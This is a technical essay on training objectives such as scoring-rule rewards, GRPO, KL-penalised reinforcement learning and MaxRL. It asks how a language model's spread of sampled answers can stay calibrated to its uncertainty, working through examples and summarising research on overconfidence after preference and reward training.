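# Training objectives that make a language model's output spread track its own uncertainty

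## What output spread is and what it means for it to match uncertainty

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries. *Output spread* is how the model's probability divides among those answers. Researchers use it as a warning sign because disagreement among the answers often goes with error. More recently, some researchers have trained models to make this sign more reliable, but "reliable" has several meanings, which call for different training.

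Suppose a question has three candidate answers, A, B and C, and exactly one is right. The information in the model supports A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. These probabilities are the model's *belief*. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) defines belief statistically, using the set of problems that the model cannot yet tell apart. The model can only give all of these problems the same answer frequencies, and its belief is the proportion of them for which each answer is correct. In the example, there might be a hundred such questions, with A correct for sixty, B for thirty and C for ten. A model that learned to tell these questions apart would have a sharper belief about each.

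Most of the objectives below use reinforcement learning, which treats the model as a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A sampled response is called a *rollout*, and the rollouts drawn for one prompt form a *group*.

Spread also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens even more likely when it is below 1. At temperature 1, samples follow the policy's own probabilities, so it is the natural setting for defining output spread. Changing only the temperature can change accuracy. When Fan tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on the competition problems of MATH-500, a single sample was right 38.8% of the time at temperature 1 and 51.5% at 0.6.

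### From texts to answers

Two rollouts can differ in wording but give the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a question about the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is, is 0.94 when each text counts separately. Grouping the two Paris texts lowers it to 0.33, which is the relevant value for judging whether the model might be wrong.

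The first step is to sort texts into *answer classes*, each holding all the responses that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues put two responses in one class if each entails the other in the context of the question. They used a small language model to judge entailment. Checked against 300 hand-labelled cases, it was right 92.7% of the time on a trivia dataset and 95.5% on a reading-comprehension dataset. Mathematical responses are easier to sort because a program can extract and compare their final answers. Responses with no usable answer also need a class, and Fan assigns them an "empty" class.

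The sorting can go wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a question about when a television service launched. Some samples gave only the year and others gave the full date. Their method put these in separate classes, so it rated the model as uncertain even though its answers were consistent. How fine the classes should be depends on what the person asking wanted to know, and no algorithm can determine that in general.

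If we draw ten rollouts for the running example, six might give A, three B and one C. We can compute a confidence from these counts in several ways.

- The *share of the top class* is 6/10, or 0.6. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use this one, with fifty samples per question.
- The *agreement rate* belongs to a single rollout: it is the share of the other rollouts in the group that give the same answer. Each A rollout agrees with five of the other nine (0.56), each B rollout with two of nine (0.22), and the lone C with none. The average over the group is 0.40.
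- *Semantic entropy* is the entropy over answer classes, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each class. Here it is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, turn it into a confidence by taking exp(−entropy), which gives 0.41.

The same ten samples therefore give a confidence of 0.6 or about 0.4, depending on the measure. If the policy's frequencies equal its belief, the top share estimates the chance that the *most common* answer is right, while average agreement estimates the chance that *one random rollout* is right, which is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. (The batch above gave 0.40, but the average over many batches is 0.46.) The exponential of the negative entropy estimates neither. With enough samples, it is always at or below the random-rollout figure, so a policy that reproduced its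 belief perfectly would look slightly underconfident by this measure, at 0.41 against 0.46.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of a frequency. If the true frequency of A is 0.6, its share in a batch of ten lands between 0.4 and 0.8 about 90% of the time.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is *calibrated* if answers held with confidence c are right a fraction c of the time. In the version that Nakkiran and colleagues use, when the top class holds 70% of the samples, it should be correct 70% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Questions are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. ECE is zero when average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

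*Discrimination* is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence. A common measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its ECE is exactly zero, because all the answers fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Yu and colleagues warn about this case, and it is a good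 reason to distrust any paper that reports ECE alone. In the opposite case, the model gives its 600 right answers a confidence of 0.95 and its 400 wrong ones 0.85. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, but the ECE is 0.37, mostly because the wrong answers have a confidence of 0.85. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because anyone with some labelled questions can rescale the scores without changing their order, whereas no rescaling can rank answers that all have the same score.

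Spread helps predict error even in models that nobody trained for the purpose. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores shared meaning. But these measures miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. A model that learned a popular misconception will repeat it in all ten samples, and every measure above will then indicate full confidence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address such errors. *Position*, a 2026 ICML paper, calls most of the field's methods unsupervised clustering because they measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. That seems right for methods that use samples alone, but a trainer can also have the correct answers.

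### Three meanings of a match

In the most literal sense, output spread matches uncertainty when the model gives each answer as often as it believes that answer is correct. In the running example, the policy gives A in 60% of samples, B in 30% and C in 10%, which psychologists call probability matching. Fan argues that this is the right target on problems the model cannot tell apart. The forty questions whose answer is B or C still get an occasional correct sample, which later training can learn from, and a majority vote still returns A. However, a single rollout is right 46% of the time, while always answering A would be right 60% of the time. Training that applies scoring rules to sampled answers aims for this kind of match.

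A looser meaning is that samples agree when the model is right and scatter when it is wrong. Yu and colleagues want correct rollouts to form one tight class and incorrect ones to be dispersed, so that agreement becomes a signal of correctness. The sample frequencies then no longer have to equal any probability. On a question the model gets wrong, ten samples would ideally give ten different answers, even if the model's belief is split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among three answers and gives no support to the other seven. This meaning puts more emphasis on discrimination and less on calibration. A policy can only separate right from wrong in this way between questions it can tell apart. It gives the hundred indistinguishable questions the same answer frequencies, so its samples cannot agree on the sixty where A is right and scatter on the other forty. Rewards based on agreement between samples fall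 under this looser meaning.

In other cases, the frequencies should match a distribution supplied from outside the model. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, study prompts that describe a distribution and ask for one draw from it, as when a model simulates survey respondents or flips a biased coin. Only the frequencies over many draws can be right or wrong. Models can be very bad at this. When told that a coin comes up heads with probability 0.005, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 0.678. Like *Sample What You Say*, *MaD-RL* (2026) trains toward a target distribution. It fits the shares of predefined response categories to proportions that the user specifies, while also rewarding performance on the task.

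The literal meaning and the supplied-distribution meaning share much of their mathematics, since both involve moving a vector of output frequencies toward a vector of probabilities. The trainer has the whole target vector when the distribution is supplied, but when the target is the model's belief, the trainer has only one correct answer per question and never observes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Success at one is therefore weak evidence of success at the other. For example, a model could simulate biased coin flips perfectly and still be very overconfident about trivia.

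An alternative design trains the model's *stated confidence*, a probability it writes next to a single answer, instead of the spread. Calibration and discrimination apply to stated confidence just as they do to scores computed from samples.

### Spread that has nothing to do with ignorance

Suppose we ask a model to name a city on the Rhine, and ten samples give Cologne six times, Basel three times and Strasbourg once. The counts are the same as in the running example, so the top share, agreement rate and entropy are also the same. But the chance of error is zero, because all three cities are on the Rhine.

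Statisticians distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is inherent in what is being predicted. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no further data or context would improve on a 50% forecast of heads. For language models, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) also counts variation as aleatoric when a question is ambiguous or has several good answers. A model's answers may therefore vary even when it has the relevant knowledge.

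Answer counts alone cannot separate these cases. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, report that current uncertainty estimators do well on unambiguous questions but perform nearly at random on ambiguous ones. So matching spread to the chance of being wrong is a sensible goal only where one answer class is right, or where the grader has a list of every acceptable answer. Most experiments in this area use trivia or mathematics, which mostly meet that condition. Training a model to narrow its spread whenever it is sure would be a mistake for requests such as a poem or a baby name, which have many acceptable answers.

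### Rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces rollouts, each rollout is scored, and an update makes high-scoring rollouts more probable. Two kinds of score are most common. A *correctness reward* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it requires questions whose answers a program or another model can check. A *preference reward* is used for everything else. People, or models standing in for them, compare pairs of responses, and a separate model learns from those comparisons to score individual responses. Both rewards are computed for one response at a time, so neither depends on how often the policy would have answered differently.

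*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is the method that most of the work on spread builds on. As Arabi and colleagues describe it, GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, scores each one, and subtracts the group's mean reward from each score. The result is the rollout's *advantage*. The update then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it limits how far the policy can move.)

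For the ten rollouts above, on a question where A is correct, the mean reward is 0.6, so each A rollout has an advantage of +0.4 and each of the other four has −0.6. The three B rollouts and the single C rollout get the same advantage, even though the Bs agree with one another. If all ten rollouts had been right, or all ten wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. GRPO is convenient here because it already samples a group of rollouts. A trainer can compute agreement rates or answer frequencies from that group without drawing more samples, and can change what the policy learns by changing only the reward.

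### Proper scoring rules

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the first attempt to reward honest forecasts to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a way to score weather forecasts that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs. A scoring rule takes a probability forecast and the outcome and returns a penalty. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes b minimizes their expected penalty by forecasting b. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

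Brier's own rule, the *Brier score*, is the squared error between the forecast and what happened. Treat the policy's answer frequencies q as the forecast. If A is correct, the score for frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is (0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. If B is correct it is 0.86, and if C is correct it is 1.26. Weighted by the belief, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 0.54. For any other frequencies, a little algebra gives

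expected Brier score = Σ (q − b)² + (1 − Σ b²),

where both sums run over the answers. The second term is fixed by the belief, at 0.54. The first is the squared distance between frequencies and belief, and it vanishes only when the two are equal. That is strict propriety. The table compares a few choices and adds what each would earn from a correctness reward, whose expected value is Σ b·q.

| Frequencies of A, B, C | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected correctness reward (higher is better) |
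| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (the belief) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 each | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The columns have different optima. The correctness reward is the kind that *SanSi* (2026) says "trains the answer, not the probability." Under it, any probability moved from B or C to A is a gain, so the optimum is always to answer A.

A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper would not help much. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of zero–one loss, which for a yes-or-no event depends only on whether the forecast fell on the correct side of one half. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by being dishonest, but a forecast of 0.51 scores the same as one of 0.99, so they have no reason to prefer the honest number.

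The other standard strictly proper rule is the *logarithmic score*, −ln q(correct answer). The lowest expected log score a forecaster can achieve is the entropy of the belief, which has the same formula as semantic entropy. In the running example, the honest forecast achieves this minimum of 0.90. Its expected Brier score is 0.54, the probability that two independent samples disagree. The two scores differ most in how they penalise certainty. Always answering A has an expected Brier score of 0.80 but an infinite expected log score, because it gives zero probability to answers that might be correct. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, minimises the log score token by token.

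## Why pretraining produces matching spread and reward maximisation removes it

Pretraining scores a model on tokens, yet many pretrained models also have calibrated answers. This is partly because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the token penalties add up to −ln of the probability of the whole text. Pretraining therefore applies the logarithmic score to complete answers as well as to tokens, and a model that reached the lowest possible expected score would have calibrated probabilities for both.

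No real model gets that far, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain much. Nakkiran and colleagues found a weaker condition that an imperfect model can meet. Suppose that on questions where the top answer class holds 70% of a model's samples, that answer is right only 60% of the time. On those questions, multiplying the probability of every text in the top class by 0.64 and rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 would reduce the top class's share to 60% and lower the expected log loss by about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's top shares are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

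To prove this, let the multiplier be e^τ, where τ may depend on the top share c but on nothing else about the question. At τ = 0, the slope of the expected loss is c minus the accuracy of the top answer on questions with that share. If the two are equal, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex in τ, no other τ gives a lower loss. If they differ, a small change in τ in one direction lowers the loss. The argument works for any way of sorting texts into classes.

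Pretraining still has to find these patches. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which is plausible but only partly proved. A patch to an answer class may not be easy to learn, because the model has to apply it one token at a time, starting with the first word. To scale down the class "Paris" by a factor of 0.64, the model has to scale each candidate token according to how likely Paris would be after that token. A token that makes Paris certain gets a factor of 0.64, a token that rules Paris out gets 1, and a token that leaves it at 50% gets 0.82. If the model can already compute those probabilities, the patch needs only a small extra circuit.

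A base model (one with pretraining only) should therefore be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

### Testing the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematical datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-style problems), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA's makers chose questions that were hard for earlier GPT models. Each prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with chain-of-thought reasoning (working through the steps before answering). The researchers drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and compared the top share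 with how often the top answer was right.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. Size made no noticeable difference to calibration. Models with under a billion parameters get far more questions wrong than large ones, but their samples also disagree more, by about the right amount. In contrast, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, but it measured the probabilities of lettered options rather than the spread of free answers.

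I trust this finding within limits. It concerns only the top share, so it falls short of probability matching. A model can pass the test with a top share of 0.6 and still divide the other 0.4 badly. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the stronger property to hold in general, because it would require too many patches to learn. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data, so it gives no reason to expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common human misconceptions.

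Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, point out that a model may give quite different answer distributions for two paraphrases of the same question, so the spread for a single wording may not reflect uncertainty about what the question means. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they found that sampling once from each of six paraphrases was more informative about errors than sampling six times from one wording. They call this better calibration, but they measured AUROC, so in the terms used here it is better discrimination. The two papers are compatible, since shares can be right on average over many questions even if the share for any one question shifts with its phrasing.

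Chain-of-thought reasoning broke the calibration of base models on mathematics by making them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality of the samples. For example, if 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 each reach a different wrong one, the top answer's share is 0.6, even though that answer is right nearly every time on questions like this. The same base models were calibrated when they had to answer at once, so mathematics itself wasn't the cause. The theory requires that a model can predict its final answer before it starts, and a model that works through a problem usually can't.

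To test the condition more directly, the researchers added a small trainable adapter to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to produce each model's final answers from the question without any reasoning. They did this on GSM8K for all three answer styles, which gave 15 cases. Calibration error was low when the adapter closely reproduced the model's answer distribution and high when it didn't, which happened mostly in the chain-of-thought cases. The results support the theory, which this test could have refuted, but 15 cases from one model family and one dataset are limited evidence.

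Models with further training after pretraining did worse, and many were overconfident, with top shares above their accuracy. The most useful comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The first is the base model. The second had supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example responses using the same log loss as pretraining. The third had supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The miscalibration therefore seems to come from the change of objective rather than from teaching a model to follow instructions, though this evidence covers only one lineage.

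The paper's abstract describes the effect of reinforcement learning on calibration as systematic, which is a little strong. With chain-of-thought prompts, instruction-tuned models were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 but underconfident on GSM8K. I suspect this depends partly on the starting point, because a base model whose reasoning samples are too scattered can be sharpened a good deal before it becomes overconfident. Still, the general direction is well known. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

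### What a reward does to the spread

Expected reward for correctness is linear in the answer frequencies, so it is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer. In the running example, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises the expected reward by 0.003, whether A currently has 60% or 98%. Under the log score, the marginal value of probability on A is A's chance of being right, 0.6, divided by its current frequency, so it shrinks as that frequency grows. When the frequencies equal the model's belief, the marginal value is 1 for every answer, and moving probability between answers can't raise the expected score.

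Reward maximisation can also discourage a model from admitting ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a reward did the same, a model would raise its expected reward by moving any probability it puts on "I don't know" to a guess that might be right.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how fast the spread goes. They study an idealised policy that adjusts one adjustable score per answer by following the exact gradient of the expected reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' frequencies then changes at a rate of

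p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where p is an answer's frequency and a is its advantage. If the running example starts from the belief, the average reward is 0.46. A has an advantage of 0.14 and B of −0.16, so the log ratio of A to B grows at a rate of 0.6 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.132.

When two answers are equally good, the frequencies in that formula favour the more common one. Suppose that, when asked for a city on the Rhine, the policy says Cologne 50% of the time, Basel 30% and a wrong city 20%. Cologne and Basel have the same advantage, 0.2, but Cologne is more frequent, so its lead over Basel grows. Reward training can therefore remove harmless variety along with the variety that signals doubt.

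Trainers usually restrain the policy with a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖ref) = Σ q ln(q/ref), which is zero when the policy's frequencies q equal the reference and grows as they move apart. The best policy now has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the frequencies summing to 1, gives

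reward − β(ln(q/ref) + 1) + constant = 0,

and therefore q is proportional to ref × exp(reward/β).

Suppose the reference policy is perfectly calibrated, so it gives each answer with a frequency equal to its belief that the answer is correct. The policy can't distinguish the hundred questions in the example, so its average reward for an answer equals that answer's chance of being correct. The table shows the best policy at several penalty strengths. A is correct 60% of the time in every row, so the last column shows how much the top share overstates A's accuracy.

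| Penalty strength β | Frequencies of A, B, C | Chance that one sample is right | Overconfidence of the top share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68, 0.25, 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.82, 0.15, 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| No penalty | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The penalty therefore limits the overconfidence, but any finite β still gives a policy more confident than its evidence supports, even when it starts out perfectly calibrated and the reward is perfectly accurate. A preference reward that favours confident wording would add a separate distortion. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. Some recent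 training recipes omit the penalty.

### An early repair by temperature

In 2022, years before these analyses, Kadavath and colleagues examined a policy trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. The researchers presented this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix.

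The formula for the best policy suggests that the repair should work if the reward rises linearly with the logarithm of the reference probability, because training then raises every probability to the same power and rescales. If that power were 2.5, training would turn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. A temperature of 2.5 would restore the original frequencies exactly, because it raises every probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales. The rewards in the table don't rise this way. In the β = 0.1 row, restoring the ratio of A to B takes a temperature of 5.3 and restoring the ratio of B to C takes 2.8, so no single temperature recovers the belief. No temperature can restore an answer whose probability has reached zero.

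Multiple-choice tests are also the easy case, because the whole answer is one letter. In a long response, the temperature acts on every token, including those in the middle of a calculation. The model that Fan tested on MATH-500 was already much less accurate at temperature 1 than at 0.6, so a temperature of 2.5 would probably ruin a chain of reasoning.

### The target behind a correctness reward

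Several papers from late 2025 and 2026 describe reinforcement learning as matching an implicit target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works this out for rewards of 1 or 0. Without a KL penalty, there is no unique target, because a policy that always repeats one correct response gets the same expected reward as one that uses every correct response. With the penalty, the target is again the reference times exp(reward/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy with incorrect responses removed and correct ones kept in their original proportions.

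How close the policy gets to that limit depends on where it starts. If the reference is right with probability s, the share of correct responses in the target is

s·exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s·exp(1/β)).

According to Dymetman's figures, reaching a target of 90% correct responses requires β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. A reference model that is already right 90% of the time needs no change. Using a single β for a whole dataset therefore sharpens outputs by very different amounts on different questions, and none of these amounts depends on what the model's evidence supports.

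In this literature, "diversity" means variety among correct *responses*, such as different proofs of one theorem, and the filtered model keeps that variety. When a question has only one right answer class, the filtered model gives that answer every time, so its output spread is zero. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trains explicitly toward the filtered model and covers more theorems on a benchmark of formal proofs than earlier methods do. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the model's output spread still signals its doubt.

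The interesting case for calibration is a policy that can't reproduce the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy problem in which a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, is correct if the last token equals the first. The reference model's sequences are correct about 35% of the time. In the policy being trained, the last token depends only on the middle one, so the policy can't follow the rule in general. It can still be correct without using the first token if it produces only a few sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

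The hundred indistinguishable questions put a policy in the same position. The filtered model would answer A on sixty of them, B on thirty and C on ten, but the policy can't match those answers question by question. Its own answers depend on how training measures the mismatch. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the *reverse* KL divergence, KL(policy‖target), which mainly penalises responses that the target rarely gives. As β shrinks, this leads the policy to always answer A. The *forward* divergence, KL(target‖policy), penalises giving low probability to any response that the target does give. Averaged over the hundred questions, it is smallest when the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which match the belief.

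Fitting the filtered model by forward divergence lowers accuracy. In Dymetman's toy problem, the best-fitting policy of the same limited type is correct only about 39% of the time, while the collapsed policy is correct almost always. In the running example, the figures are 46% and 60%.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats both pretraining and reinforcement learning as matching a target distribution. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise the forward divergence to a fixed target, the data. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward has a moving target, the current policy with its incorrect responses removed. In an ideal update, every response with the same reward gets the same multiplier, so the proportions among correct responses don't change. This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, in whose analysis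 Cologne gains probability relative to Basel. The papers differ in what they treat as a small step. Huang and colleagues limit the change in response probabilities, whereas Sinha and colleagues limit the change in the underlying scores. A real network does neither exactly, so I wouldn't conclude from the formula alone that collapse among equally good answers is inevitable.

Huang and colleagues give sampling noise as another reason to expect the spread to shrink. Imagine a policy that gives two answers equally often and retrains on its own samples, with the same reward for both answers. If one answer happens to make up 60% of a batch, the policy moves toward 60/40 or 40/60, depending on which answer it was. These two moves cancel on average, but either one lowers the entropy. Repeated many times, such random steps reduce the spread.

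They also warn that falling entropy does not prove harm. A policy's entropy over responses has three parts: uncertainty about whether the response is correct, the spread among correct responses, and the spread among incorrect ones. In their experiments, incorrect responses were usually several times as spread out as correct ones, so entropy falls when a model simply becomes more accurate. To protect the spread among correct responses, they penalise changes in that part alone. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics, this allowed higher reward than an ordinary KL penalty while keeping the variety of correct solutions. But the penalty does not constrain how probability is divided between correct and incorrect responses, which calibration depends on.

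The same scheme does point to an objective that would preserve calibration. If the policy minimises the forward divergence to its own filtered version, it maximises the average *logarithm* of its chance of being right, an objective known as MaxRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average chance itself. On questions with one right answer class, MaxRL is the log score applied to answers instead of tokens. It weights each question by 1 divided by the policy's chance of getting it right. If the policy answers A, B and C with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sixty questions where A is right have a total weight of 60/0.6 = 100. The thirty B questions have 30/0.3 = 100 and the ten C questions have 10/0.1 = 100, so the three answers get equal weight and the policy keeps its frequencies. With the ordinary reward, the weights are 60, 30 and 10, and the policy moves toward always answering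 A.

Sinha and colleagues reach nearly the same correction. They divide each reward by the frequency of the answer that earned it, and prove that frequencies proportional to reward are then a fixed point of training. If the reward is the chance of being correct, those frequencies match the model's belief. They designed the method to preserve several good outcomes and tested it on tasks that have them. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version found all four and cut the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. For questions with one right answer, the original GRPO cancels the correction, because every correct rollout in a group gets the same multiplier and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes it.

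## Scoring rules applied to the model's own sampled answers

Dividing a correct answer's reward by its frequency turns the correctness reward into the log score. Subtracting the frequency instead leads to the Brier score. Let c(a) be 1 if answer a is correct and 0 otherwise, and let p(a) be the policy's probability of giving a. Each rollout with answer a then earns

c(a) − p(a).

The reward for a right answer is larger when the policy rarely gives it, and the penalty for a wrong answer is larger when the policy gives it often. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) traces this reward to an open imitation of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. Jev's maker calls its method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the details.

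### From the reward to the Brier score

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, samples an answer and moves the policy along ∇ln p(a), the direction that makes the answer more likely, in proportion to the reward. Averaging that step over all the answers the policy might sample gives

Σ p(a)·(c(a) − p(a))·∇ln p(a) = Σ (c(a) − p(a))·∇p(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (p(a) − c(a))².

The first equality holds because p∇ln p = ∇p. The last sum is the Brier score, so the average update follows its negative gradient, scaled by half. Over many questions that the policy can't distinguish, c(a) averages to the belief b(a), and the push on each answer becomes b(a) − p(a). This is zero for every answer when p(a) = b(a), so the optimum is probability matching.

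The result also holds for a model that reasons before it answers. Many texts then end in the same answer, and p(a) is the sum of their probabilities. If each text receives the reward for its final answer, the gradients of the texts' probabilities add up to ∇p(a), and the rest of the derivation doesn't change.

With c(a) alone, the same steps give Σ c(a)∇p(a), the gradient of the probability of answering correctly. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) identifies this probability as the objective of plain REINFORCE. Antunes and colleagues expect a model trained this way to be overconfident.

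Training must treat p(a) inside the reward as a fixed number, recomputed at each step but never differentiated. If the update also differentiated this p(a), it would maximise the average reward, Σ b(a)p(a) − Σ p(a)². For the belief 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the maximum is at frequencies of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22, which are flatter than the belief. The average reward is therefore a poor measure of progress, because it is zero at the correct optimum and higher at these flatter frequencies.

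### An example with eight rollouts

A language model doesn't directly output p(a), its probability of giving the free-text answer a, but the other rollouts in the group provide an estimate. They are independent samples from the same policy, so a rollout's agreement rate, the fraction of the others that give the same answer, equals p(a) on average. The reward becomes correctness minus agreement rate.

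Suppose eight rollouts give A six times, B once and C once. Each A rollout agrees with five of the other seven, a fraction of 0.714. The B and C rollouts agree with none of the others. The table gives each rollout's reward, depending on which answer is right.

| Right answer | Each A rollout | The B rollout | The C rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.714 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.714 | 0 | 1 |
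| Average over the belief 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.114 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Same average for the correctness reward | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The policy answered A in 75% of the rollouts, but the belief assigns it only 60%, so training lowers A's probability on average. The correctness reward would raise it instead.

C earns a positive reward even though its share of the batch, 12.5%, is slightly above the belief of 10%, because its only rollout matches none of the others. In a batch where C appears twice, each C rollout averages 0.1 − 1/7, or −0.043. If the policy's true frequency of C is 12.5%, a C rollout averages −0.025 over many batches, which correctly pushes that frequency down.

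The reward also gives a useful signal in some cases where GRPO with a correctness reward gives none. If the right answer to this question is D, all eight rollouts are wrong and all their correctness rewards are zero. With agreement subtracted, each A rollout earns −0.714 and the other two earn 0, so the policy learns to stop repeating A even though none of the rollouts answered D. If all eight rollouts agree, however, the policy still learns nothing, so the method can preserve spread but can't bring back an answer that the policy no longer samples.

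*SanSi* points out that with two options, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation removes the information that calibration needs, which is how far the policy's probability was from the outcome. The divided advantages depend only on which option received the higher reward and how often each was sampled.

### Each training question has one answer

A more important limit is that the averages over 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 don't describe any single question. Each question has a fixed answer, and the Brier score on that question is best when the policy always gives that answer. In the first row of the table, where A is right, the A rollouts get the highest reward, so training pushes toward A even though A is already overrepresented.

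The model's answers stay spread out only because it uses the same policy across questions. On the hundred questions it cannot tell apart, the training updates toward A, B and C balance when its answer probabilities match its belief. Once the model can recognise a question, only that question's updates determine how it answers, and the spread of its answers to that question shrinks toward zero.

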